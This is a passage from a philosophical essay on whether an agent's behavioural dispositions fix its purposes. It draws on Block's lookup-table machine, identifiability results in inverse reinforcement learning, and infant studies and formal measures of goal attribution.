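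If people steer the body, we can easily imagine that their purpose differs from the one it seems to have. They might walk it to the refrigerator and make it take out a beer so that the neighbours won't suspect anything. Block has a similar example, in which a tiny person who reads only Chinese sits inside a robot and looks up what you would do in a manual of your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, it answers "Heraclitus". The person inside is trying to follow the manual and has no idea that anyone has asked a question.

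The body's movements therefore don't fix the purposes of whoever is steering it, any more than a puppet's movements fix the puppeteer's. The steerers have their own dispositions. They might leave the beer alone if the neighbours moved away, and the tiny person would make the robot say "Hume" if the manual had a different entry. So they are not behavioural twins of anyone who wants a beer or admires Heraclitus.

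The case threatens the claim about dispositions only if the body alone is the agent, so we have to decide where the agent ends, as we did with the ant and its fluke. If the agent is the body alone, it would collapse if the radio signal were blocked, and a person with a brain would not, so their dispositions differ. If the agent includes the computer, it may have a true twin, but it differs from Block's robot only in that its table is further away.

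### Wishes without action

In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, creatures that care a great deal about the weather but can't act and aren't even disposed to act. One may hope for sun tomorrow while another hopes for rain. Their outward dispositions are the same, since neither has any. If such creatures are possible, desire does not supervene on dispositional behaviour. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks Strawson achieves his main aim, which is to show that wanting is not at its core a disposition to act.

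An obvious objection is that the Weather Watchers would act if they thought they could change the weather. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) reports Strawson's answer to this kind of objection. He says the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would do so if someone first arranged it into an opera lover. This restriction seems right, and it applies to creatures who would need new bodies before they could do anything.

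Milligan would like to reach the same conclusion about ordinary people. In his example, a man wants his friend's theory about what a substance on a distant planet is made of to be true, but only for his friend's sake. Milligan thinks the man can want this without being disposed to act. But the man is already an agent, and if he came to believe that pressing a button would make the theory true, he would presumably press it. Milligan accepts that a change of belief can trigger a real disposition, since an opera lover must realise that the opera has ended before he applauds. He thinks we need a further restriction to exclude cases like the button.

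Resolving this disagreement about desire would not by itself tell us anything about purpose, because the Weather Watchers don't act. In Peirce's terms, their desires are not operative.

However, we can supply the missing step, because Strawson is concerned only with outward action, and people also do things in their heads. Suppose one Weather Watcher adds up last month's rainfall to forecast tomorrow's weather, while another does the same sum to get to sleep. They have different purposes and no outward behaviour. If this is possible, not every purpose supervenes on outward dispositions.

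A defender of the claim could restrict it to the purposes of outward behaviour, which most of the dispute is about. She could instead count mental arithmetic as behaviour. The two Weather Watchers would then differ in their dispositions, since only one would stop adding when he felt drowsy. But the base would then include things that other people could not observe, and much of the pattern view's appeal was that anyone could check it.

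### Two evolved brains

Larissa Albantakis's *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) compares simulated creatures called animats. They live in a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high, where blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right. An animat has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain is a network of at most eight elements, each either on or off: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. Fifty separate populations began with no connections in their brains and evolved for 60,000 generations. Thirteen of them ended with animats that never made a mistake.

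In six of the thirteen, the brain contained feedback. Albantakis compares one of these brains with one in which signals travel only from the sensors towards the motors, using Φ, a measure from integrated information theory, which is a theory of consciousness. Roughly, Φ is the information about a system's own past and future states that is lost when the system is divided in the way that loses the least. The one-way brain has a Φ of zero because at least one part of it is unaffected by the rest. In the other brain, two hidden elements constrain each other, so that pair has a Φ above zero.

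Albantakis concludes that the pair forms a unit in its own right, whereas in the one-way brain any boundary we draw is arbitrary. She thinks a goal must mean something to the system that has it, so we need to know what the system is as well as what it does. We can describe either animat perfectly as trying to catch small blocks, but the experimenter built that rule into the world, and Albantakis thinks we can't learn anything from that description about what matters to the animat. Searching the animat's brain for information about the blocks doesn't solve the problem, because an observer has to choose which features of the world to look for.

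Albantakis's two animats score equally well but are not behavioural twins. The perfect animats used a variety of strategies, and two of them might react quite differently to a block of size 2. The integrated brain could still have an exact behavioural twin with a Φ of zero, because Albantakis also says that a one-way network with enough elements and time could in principle do any task.

A bigger gap is that she doesn't credit either animat with goals of its own. She thinks that would take far more mechanisms than they have, so her comparison concerns one condition for having goals, unity, which the one-way brain fails and the other meets. Whether unity is a condition depends on what having a goal involves. She asks what structure a system needs to experience goals, but if an agent can have a purpose without experiencing anything, the one-way brain's lack of unity may not count against it.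 If purpose depended on past selection, as Millikan thinks, the two brains would not differ in purpose, since both were selected for catching small blocks and avoiding large ones.

### Would a longer test tell them apart?

We could tell the spartan from the painless man, and the steered body from a person with a brain, by testing them further, until we changed the stories to rule this out. With Block's machine, the obvious test is to keep talking after the hour is up. Block answers that the programmers could prepare the machine for a conversation of any given length, and that people can't talk forever either.

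Block grants a critic's point that a person could go on indefinitely if we ignored death, boredom and the limits of memory, while the machine would still run out of entries. But he argues that we can say which limits to ignore only by distinguishing memory from language, motivation and other parts of the mind. A defender of the claim about dispositions can't use those distinctions without adding inner organisation to the supervenience base. She could appeal instead to what each would do in a longer conversation, but Block could then make the machine's list longer.

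### Could there be such twins?

Another reply is that the table would be too large for such a twin to exist in our universe. Dennett, who commented on an early version of Block's paper, proposed counting something as intelligent only if it gives sensible answers without a search that grows exponentially. Dennett usually leaves the inner workings open, so this is stricter than we might expect. Block replied that the proposal concedes his point, because how a system searches is a fact about what happens inside it.

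Block's machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Logical possibility is also enough for an objection to the strong claim that behavioural twins could not possibly differ in purpose. Someone who claims only that dispositions fix purpose given our laws of nature can more easily dismiss a table with 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, though Block suggests that matter might turn out to be infinitely divisible, which could make such a table physically possible.

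Smaller tables are a possible objection even to this weaker claim. If each trial in Albantakis's simulation starts afresh, a block can begin in any of 16 positions relative to the animat, drift in either of two directions and have either of two sizes. That makes 64 kinds of trial of about 36 steps each, so a table of some 2,300 moves, which any home computer could hold, would reproduce everything an animat does there. But few people would insist that an eight-element brain has purposes. A woman who wants her nephew home for Christmas undoubtedly has a purpose, but a table that reproduced her behaviour would be impossible to build.

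### Purpose or consciousness?

Another possible reason Block's machine seems to lack purposes is that we picture it as having no experiences. Ruth can walk to the station to catch the train while thinking about something else. If she can have that purpose without being aware of it at the time, an agent with no awareness at all might have purposes too. We could then agree that the machine experiences nothing and still hold that it is trying to get the nephew to visit.

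Pelczar's view shows how someone could separate the two questions. He argues that having beliefs and other cognitive properties consists in how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, whatever lies between them. The body run by spreadsheets therefore thinks. About consciousness he claims only that it goes with these properties by a law of nature, so there could have been a world with different laws in which the same system felt nothing. If purposes are like beliefs in this respect, the system would have them in either world. (Pelczar is not a behaviourist, since he looks at the signals that enter and leave the brain, and not at what the body does.)

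Block would deny that he has confused intelligence with consciousness. He says we judge the machine unintelligent because what it does with a question is extremely simple. This fairly explains why the machine seems stupid, but simplicity is a poor reason to deny that something has a purpose. The *Portia* spider also steers by a simple rule, and it still seems to be trying to catch its prey. A machine run by a lookup table could correct its course in many situations where the spider's rule would lead the spider astray. A critic could reply that the spider has its rule because the rule helped earlier spiders eat, or that the spider has to hunt to stay alive. But then the relevant difference is the spider's history or its need for food, not the table's simplicity.

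## Whether behaviour can single out one goal

Block's challenge to the claim that dispositions fix purpose required a second agent that matched Aunt Bertha in everything she would say, but another challenge requires only one agent. If everything an agent would do fits several goals equally well, it is hard to see how its behaviour could make one of them its purpose. Scheffler raised a similar problem about a cat at a mousehole, but we could tell the cat's possible goals apart by moving the smell of mice and seeing what the cat does. In some formal models, several goals fit what the agent would do in every situation, so no such test can tell them apart.

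### An agent that always turns left

Suppose an agent wanders through a maze and turns left at every junction, whatever lies down either path. "Turn left" is then its whole policy, the rule giving what it does in each situation. At least three accounts of the agent fit this policy:

| Agent | Score for left | Score for right | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
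| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Takes the lower score |
| Habitual agent | 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the scores |

In formal work, the scores make up a reward function, which represents the agent's goal. The rule for choosing is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The maximiser favours left and gets it, the minimiser favours right but always acts against its own preference, and the habitual agent favours neither.

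Putting food down the right-hand path would not help us choose between these accounts, because we already know that the agent would still turn left. The accounts differ only on what would happen if the scores changed. If we swapped the maximiser's scores, it would turn right, whereas the habitual agent would turn left whatever the scores. But swapping the scores would change the agent, not its circumstances, like taking away Amelie's desire to meet Carol.

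### Any goal fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that every policy has this problem. They suppose that an observer already knows an agent's complete policy, π, and so has nothing more to learn by watching. A planner p and a reward function R fit the policy if

p(R) = π

Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function we give it. The habitual agent has a planner of this kind.

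So everything Ruth would do fits the goal of catching trains, but it also fits the goal of missing them if we assume a perverse enough planner. Watching her in more situations would not settle which goal she has, since π already covers them all.

This is unsurprising when the theorem allows any planner, but it matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose we can carry the left-turner down one of two paths. If it is a maximiser, it wants us to go left, and if it is a minimiser, it wants us to go right. If we toss a coin, we can expect to give the agent only half of what it wants on either account. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour and on which the helper's expected loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

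### Why simplicity does not decide

Scientists often have evidence that fits many hypotheses, and they usually prefer the simplest. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest planner and reward function that fit an agent's behaviour need not be the sensible ones.

They measure the complexity of a pair, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits a policy. The short instruction "apply p to R" gives us the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a habit that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. These degenerate pairs therefore satisfy

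K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the small number of extra bits that the instructions take up. No sensible pair can be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than c. Simplicity can't tell a goal from its opposite either. If Ruth wants to catch trains and plans well, we can put one minus sign in front of her reward function and another in front of her planner. The new pair makes her want to miss trains and plan badly, and it takes hardly any longer to describe.

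The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest name, but they would first need to know which pair was sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must describe people's biases exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a buyer's planner would have to include the size of this effect for each good. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are rational. A sensible pair therefore has to include decisions about what counts as a bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann think the policy does not determine those decisions.

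This conjecture is less convincing than the proof. A similar argument would apply to physics, where we could replace the laws of nature with a single law that everything happens exactly as it does. But the shortest full statement of that law might be the real laws and starting conditions, followed by "whatever follows from these". Likewise, the shortest description of a habit that covers everything Ruth would do may well contain a description of someone trying to catch a train. In that case the sensible pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and we could extract it from them. But we still could not use simplicity to choose between the sensible pair and its negative.

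The result is a problem for Dennett's test of a real pattern. "It wants to go left and does what it wants" saves as many bits as "it wants to go right and does the opposite", give or take a few. Dennett could reply that these are two descriptions of one pattern, but then we can't use the shortness of a description to decide which of them gives the agent's goal.

### If the agent is good at getting what it wants

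Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, usually excludes self-defeating planners by assuming that agents choose well. Even under that assumption, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. For example, if an agent gives everything the same score, whatever it does is optimal, including always turning left. They suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the constant score, but the chosen function may still not be the agent's own.

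Two reward functions can also differ without giving an agent different purposes. If we double all the maximiser's scores, or add five to each, its purpose is still to go left.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. Two hikers, Anna and Ben, always start and finish at home. Both walk for the view from the summit, but Ben also enjoys gaining height, however he gains it, and dislikes losing it just as much. Since he comes down as far as he went up, the pleasure and displeasure cancel out on every walk. On any hills, he and Anna therefore rank all walks in the same order and choose the same ones.

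The hikers illustrate what computer scientists call potential shaping. If s is the agent's present state, a its action and s′ the next state, then shaping replaces a reward function R₁ with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ can be any function of the state, such as Ben's liking for each height. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a long sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

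[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because everything after the first state cancels. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so no choice it makes can affect it.

### Changing where the paths lead

An agent may take a path because it likes the path or because it likes what lies at the end. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how observers can separate these motives. They consider agents that choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. With n states and k actions, a reward function contains nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for how much the agent values being in each state.

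Suppose Hana comes to a fork on her morning walk, where the left-hand street leads to a café and the right-hand one to a park. Let l and r be how much she likes the two streets, and c and p how much she values reaching the café and the park. On the simplest version of the model,

log(chance of left ÷ chance of right) = (l + c) − (r + p)

If she goes left nine times in ten, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2. Her occasional right turns show how strong her preference is, which we could not learn if she always went left. But we still don't know whether she prefers the street or the café.

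Now suppose the café and the park swap places, and Hana starts going left half the time. The difference is then zero, so

(l + p) − (r + c) = 0

Adding the two equations and halving gives l − r = 1.1, and subtracting them and halving gives c − p = 1.1. She prefers the left-hand street to the right-hand one exactly as much as she prefers the café to the park.

More generally, Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover its reward function up to a constant. This supports the claim about dispositions, because what Hana would do if the café moved is already one of her dispositions.

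They also prove that observers can recover the reward function from two agents with different discount factors, provided these differ enough in their effects. This is less useful for the claim, because patience is a feature of the agent, not its circumstances. We could compare Hana with a less patient walker, but we would need to know beforehand that both wanted the same things.

The result about environments also requires Hana's tastes to stay the same when the café moves. Peirce's view that purposes develop raises the same difficulty. The calculation assumes, too, that Hana likes a street equally wherever it leads. If she enjoys the café only after walking down the left-hand street, we can learn nothing about the second arrangement from the first.

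In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) allow rewards to depend on where an action leads. They prove that observers who know a noisy agent's policy in one environment still can't tell apart rewards that differ by potential shaping, or that are spread differently over an action's possible outcomes but have the same average. For example, suppose a guitarist or a singer is equally likely to be playing in the left-hand street each day, and Hana finds out which only when she gets there. She would make the same choices whether she valued hearing the guitarist at 10 and the singer at 0, or each of them at 5, because the average is 5 either way.

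If the singer left town, Hana's choices would show which was true, so her full dispositions remove this ambiguity. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains, because Anna and Ben would choose the same walks as each other however we rearranged the hills. They are close to behavioural twins who want different things, but it is natural to say that both are walking to see the view and that Ben also enjoys the climb.

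Skalse and colleagues also ask what an observer can learn from an agent's actions without knowing its whole policy. An agent that always makes the best choice may never visit some places, so the observer learns very little about how it values them. Ruth's neighbours had the same problem until the trains stopped.

Later work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a wider class of situations, that a noisy agent's behaviour in one environment determines its reward function except for shaping and the scores of things that never happen. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for reward functions with a simple structure among those that fit the behaviour. Simplicity is more useful here than it was to Armstrong and Mindermann, because the planner is now fixed. But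 all these results depend on assuming the right planner. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that earlier studies assumed agents discount the future at a constant rate, which people may not do.

Other researchers try to recover only as much of the goal as they need. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward function that gives a player roughly the same best responses as the true one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead ask how well observers can predict an agent in new surroundings, assuming the agent uses a model of the world to choose its actions. They derive limits on what past behaviour can reveal. Because these limits concern only the evidence, they leave open whether the agent's complete dispositions fix its goals.

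### Goals and beliefs together

Hana's case was manageable partly because we assumed she knew where the streets led. If we also have to work out what an agent believes, many more goals will fit its behaviour. The left-turner might want cheese and believe that every path to the left leads to some.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, build a model of this larger problem, inspired by Dennett. They describe an agent's goal and beliefs together as a teleo-environment, ε. This is an imaginary world that responds to what the agent does and sends a signal whenever the agent succeeds, though the agent can't observe that signal. The imaginary world represents what the agent believes its surroundings are like and may be nothing like its real ones. An interpreter may attribute ε to an agent if the agent's policy is optimal for it, meaning that no other policy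 would be more likely to bring about at least one success. The permissible attributions for a policy π are therefore

E(π) = {ε : π is optimal for ε}

This set is never empty. If success is certain whatever the agent does, for instance, every policy is optimal. Requiring the agent's policy to be the only optimal one would exclude this trivial case, but every deterministic policy, one that involves no chance, would still qualify. McGregor and colleagues prove that each is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment, such as one in which the agent can no longer succeed once it departs from that policy. A policy that involves chance can't be the only optimal one, because it mixes deterministic policies that would do just as well.

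This model lets us attribute to the left-turner the belief that a single right turn would ruin everything, and to Dennett's lectern the same belief about moving. So we cannot tell agents from other things by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

Beliefs and goals can also compensate for each other in less contrived cases. Suppose a woman wants the people in a house to know she is there. She presses a doorbell that works nine times in ten, but she can't hear it from outside. If the bell worked, she needs to do nothing more, so she should act as if it failed and knock. We could say that she believes the bell failed and wants them to know she is there, or that she believes it probably worked but wants to make sure in case it did not. McGregor and colleagues prove that an interpreter can always choose between these two kinds of description. In the first, the interpreter updates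 the agent's beliefs after each observation as if the agent had not yet succeeded. In the second, the interpreter updates them in the ordinary way but counts only the agent's first success.

In the doorbell case, asking the woman whether she thinks the bell worked would not settle what her goal is. Her answer is behaviour too, and an interpreter who may attribute any beliefs at all can explain it with a suitable belief about what answering would achieve. The same freedom would have undermined Ramsey's method for measuring the coffee drinker's desires, which assumed that she understood the gambles.

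McGregor and colleagues think it is a strength of the model that it permits several attributions, because they treat the intentional stance as a choice. They also admit that the model offers no way yet to tell which attributions are better or more natural. It also can't distinguish a belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from a belief that the square of their number is 49. An agent that wanted seven biscuits in the jar would therefore have the same teleo-environment as one that wanted the square of their number to be 49, although people might describe the two agents' purposes differently.

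### What the results mean for supervenience

These results do not refute the claim that agents with the same dispositions must have the same purposes. They show that many goals fit one agent's dispositions, but not that two agents with those dispositions could really have different goals. The equation x² = 9 has two solutions, 3 and −3, but the rule "take the positive solution" always picks 3. Similarly, p(R) = π has many solutions, but a rule could pick the same goal for every agent with the policy π. It is hard to say what that rule would be and why we should accept it.

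One response is that something other than behaviour decides an agent's purpose, such as its inner organisation or its history. Purpose would then not supervene on dispositional behaviour. Suppose we open up three machines that always turn left. The first stores a 1 for left and picks the higher number, the second stores a 1 for right and picks the lower number, and the third has a wheel that is stuck to the left. The third seems different because nothing in it looks like a goal. But it is doubtful that the first two have different goals. An engineer could call the second machine's numbers costs and say that it turns left because left has the lower cost. A number is a reward or a cost only because of how the machine uses it, and both machines use their numbers to turn left. So the first two machines are not a clear case of agents that behave the same but have different purposes, and someone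 who thinks inner facts matter needs a better example.

Another response is that there is no fact about which goal an agent has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) allows for this in the case of beliefs, since it says that several sets of beliefs may predict a system equally well and that there may be no truth about which it has. Purposes could still supervene on dispositions, because twins would share the same indeterminacy, as Ella and her double did. The indeterminacy is easy to accept about Ben's pleasure in gaining height, if he never feels or mentions it, but much harder to accept about Ruth. There would be no fact about whether she wanted to catch her trains or miss them, so we could not say whether she had failed or finally succeeded on the morning after the trains stopped.

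A third possibility is that having a purpose partly consists in being roughly rational. On this view, wanting something involves tending to do what one believes will bring it about. An agent that always did the opposite would not have that goal, so the minimiser, as we described it, is impossible. Davidson's and Lewis's constraints on interpretation similarly rule out attributing the goal to such an agent, and they also restrict the beliefs we may attribute. The restriction on beliefs is needed to single out one goal, because a left-turner that believes a right turn would ruin everything is perfectly rational.

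Armstrong and Mindermann call such constraints normative assumptions and say that we can't deduce them from observation alone. They compare this to Hume's point that we can't deduce what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because "Ruth wants to catch the train" describes Ruth and doesn't tell her what she ought to do. But they are right that we don't learn the constraints by watching people. If the constraints are part of the concept of purpose, as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor, they can be part of the rule that picks out an agent's goals, and the supervenience claim can still be true.

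The rule can't demand perfect rationality, because people often fail to do what they want. Suppose Leon smokes every day but says he wants to give up. If we assume he always chooses what he most wants, we must conclude he wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann object to this kind of inference, since failing to reach an achievable goal does not mean that one wanted to fail. We could look at more of his dispositions. Perhaps he throws his cigarettes away when nobody is watching, and would secretly take a pill that removed the craving. These dispositions make sense if he wants to give up and finds it hard, but little sense if he is only trying to please his wife. But suppose he would take the pill on some days and flush it on others, and no account of his goals made better sense of this than its rivals. Then there may be no fact about whether he wants more to smoke or to give up.

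## How goals are inferred in practice, from infants to language models

Many goals fit even a complete policy, yet people usually settle on one after watching a few seconds of behaviour. They can do this because they start with assumptions about how agents act. Psychologists have studied these assumptions in infants and adults, and computer scientists have built similar ones into formal measures.

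### A needless jump

Infants can't tell us what they think an agent is trying to do, so psychologists time how long they look at events. An infant who sees the same event repeatedly loses interest in it, which psychologists call habituation. If she then looks longer at one of two new events, that one probably surprised her more.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method with one-year-olds. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describe the design. On a screen, a small circle repeatedly approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. In one test, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen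 it many times and the straight path was new. They seem to have expected the small circle to take the shortest path to the large one. Nine-month-olds responded the same way.

To check whether infants just like watching things jump, researchers also run control conditions, in which infants first see an agent take a roundabout route when nothing is in its way. *Teleological Stance* (2021), a meta-analysis of such studies, found no effect across 17 control conditions. In 36 experimental conditions, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a small effect. The results varied a good deal, and differences in the infants' ages explained only part of the variation. There were also signs that journals had favoured positive findings, so the true effect may be smaller.

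The jump itself was the same movement with or without the rectangle, so the infants must have taken the obstacle into account as well as the path. Csibra and Gergely express this as a principle of rational action, by which a result explains an action only if the action seems the most justifiable way of reaching that result in the circumstances. Someone who accepts the principle and knows the goal can predict a straight path when she sees the obstacle disappear, or infer an obstacle when she sees a jump. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, report that infants make this second inference too. When they see something jump as it passes behind a screen, they expect the screen to be hiding a barrier.

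Efficiency can matter more to infants than whether a movement is possible. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes an experiment in which infants aged six to eight months looked longer at someone who needlessly moved other objects before reaching for a toy than at an arm that bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm could.

### A reach for one of two toys

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested which part of a reach infants attend to. The infants watched a person reach for one of two toys, say a bear rather than a ball, until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the person reached either along a new path to the bear or along the old path to the ball. Nine-month-olds looked longer at the reach for the ball, although the arm moved as it had before. They were evidently attending to which toy the person reached for.

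Many laboratories have repeated this result. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) mention versions in which the agent picks the object up or moves its whole body towards it. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) argues that infants can infer such goals before they have experience of reaching for things themselves.

It is less clear whether infants also use the goal to predict what will happen next. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* repeated Woodward's finding with nine-month-olds and a non-human agent, but also recorded where the infants looked before the agent arrived. On the first trial after the swap, they tended to look where the goal object used to be. Yet when the agent went there and reached the other object, they looked longer, as if surprised. Ganglmayer (2019) finds no clear pattern in other studies of where infants look in advance. In one, 15-month-olds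 looked towards the goal but took longer to start. Infants may therefore find it easier to make sense of an action afterwards than to predict it.

### Does the infant attribute a desire?

The title of the 1995 paper refers to Dennett's intentional stance, which involves attributing beliefs and desires. Three years later, Csibra and Gergely argued that infants may not need to attribute either. They compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" also attributes to the chicken a mental representation of that result. To predict the straight path, an infant needs to consider only where the circle is going and whether anything is in the way.

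On their hypothesis, children start attributing beliefs and desires because the simpler method fails when someone is mistaken. If a man looks for his keys in an empty drawer, he won't find them there, but his search makes sense once we suppose he thinks they are in it. Csibra and Gergely admit that their experiments can't rule out that infants attribute desires from the beginning. They propose testing autistic children, who often have difficulty working out what others believe. If those children could still predict the straight path, then predicting actions and attributing beliefs would seem to be separate abilities.

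This only shows how infants attribute goals, so it doesn't support the pattern view, even though infants seem able to find a goal without considering anything inside the agent. The small circle was an animation and had no goal. It would not have gone round a second obstacle unless somebody had drawn it doing so. The infants saw a little of its behaviour and wrongly filled in what it would do in other circumstances. People can be right when they use the same method on a real person, but using the method isn't what makes them right.

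### Working backwards from a plan

In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum put a similar principle into mathematical form and compared it with adults' judgements. In three experiments, adults watched figures move through simple mazes and judged where they were going. The model worked out how an approximately rational agent would move if it had each possible goal, then reasoned backwards from the movement to the goal. Baker and colleagues called this inverse planning. It uses Bayes' rule:

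P(goal | path, walls) ∝ P(path | goal, walls) × P(goal)

Suppose a figure might be heading for door A or door B, and we think the two equally likely. It walks towards the left end of a wall. A gap further along the wall offers a quicker way to B, so a figure that wanted B would go left only one time in five, while one that wanted A would go left four times in five. The probability that it wants A is then

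0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Now suppose there is no gap, and the way to either door is round the left end. The figure takes the same path as before, but it would do so with either goal, so the probability that it wants A stays at one half.

The adults' judgements broadly matched the model's, which suggests that people, like the model, assume agents choose fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer has to make an assumption of this kind and cannot learn it just by watching. The experiments don't show that the assumption is true, because adults could agree with the model about every figure even if none of the figures had a goal.

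### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly an agent's behaviour supports attributing a goal to it. Following Dennett, they hold that we may attribute a goal when doing so helps us predict what the agent does. They define an agent as goal-directed with respect to a reward function, which they call a utility function, to the extent that we can predict its choices well by supposing that it optimises that function.

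In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid. The cheese is either to the left or to the right, with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which side it is on. We want to know how strongly the mouse's behaviour is directed at the cheese.

1. Score the outcomes, giving 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how mice of every level of competence would behave if they wanted the cheese, assuming as little else about them as possible.
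3. Choose the level that best predicts what this mouse does.
4. Compare that prediction with a guess that treats left and right as equally likely.

The second step produces a rule in which the probability of a choice d depends on its expected score, U(d), and on a number β that stands for competence:

P(d) = exp(β U(d)) ÷ Σ exp(β U(d′))

The sum runs over all the choices d′ that the mouse could make. When β is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better option more reliably. If it goes towards the cheese eight times in ten, the best value of β is log 2, which gives those choices a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse does is then

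0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. The same calculation gives these results for other mice:

| What the mouse does | Score with respect to the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it eight times in ten | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes left, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
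| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

Surprisingly, in the last line, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues reply that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident, and that agents that do worse than chance can be given a minus sign if preferred. We therefore can't use the measure to rule out that a mouse which always avoids the cheese secretly wants it and chooses badly, and have to do so on other grounds.

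The score also depends on where we watch the mouse. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always turns left reaches it every time and scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that follows the smell. Once we start moving the cheese, the left-turning mouse's score falls to zero, although its dispositions have not changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings. They hope that later work will separate true goals from spurious ones by changing an agent's circumstances.

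When we don't know the goal, we can try many reward functions and take the highest score. But some reward function always fits what an agent does, so we first have to decide which features of the world the goal may concern. If the goal may concern the mouse's own turns, any mouse that behaves consistently gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out and considering only outcomes, such as who gets the cheese.

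They tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid, four squares by ten, that gained points for reaching a goal square and lost them for going over a cliff. When they made the agent choose at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent still behaved perfectly, but its score for the enlarged goal fell because success at an easier goal is less impressive. A search over other reward functions still found a high score for a narrower goal than the one they had optimised the agent for, that of reaching only the nearest of the goal squares. The agent did head for those squares, but only because they were nearest.

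### Mice without cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with some awkward variations on the mouse:

- There is no cheese in the grid, so no route is better than any other, and wandering about at random is as good a way as any of getting some.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move at all, so again nothing distinguishes its best behaviour from its worst.
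- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the first case that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues had proved that an agent scores zero with respect to anything its choices can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so every way of behaving there is equally directed at cheese. This is true only in the sense that none of them is directed at cheese at all.

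A stronger objection is that the mouse may be looking for cheese even though there is none. It would then have a purpose and still score zero. Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole raises the same difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence, not a lack of goal-directedness. We could get more evidence by putting cheese in the grid and watching what the mouse does.

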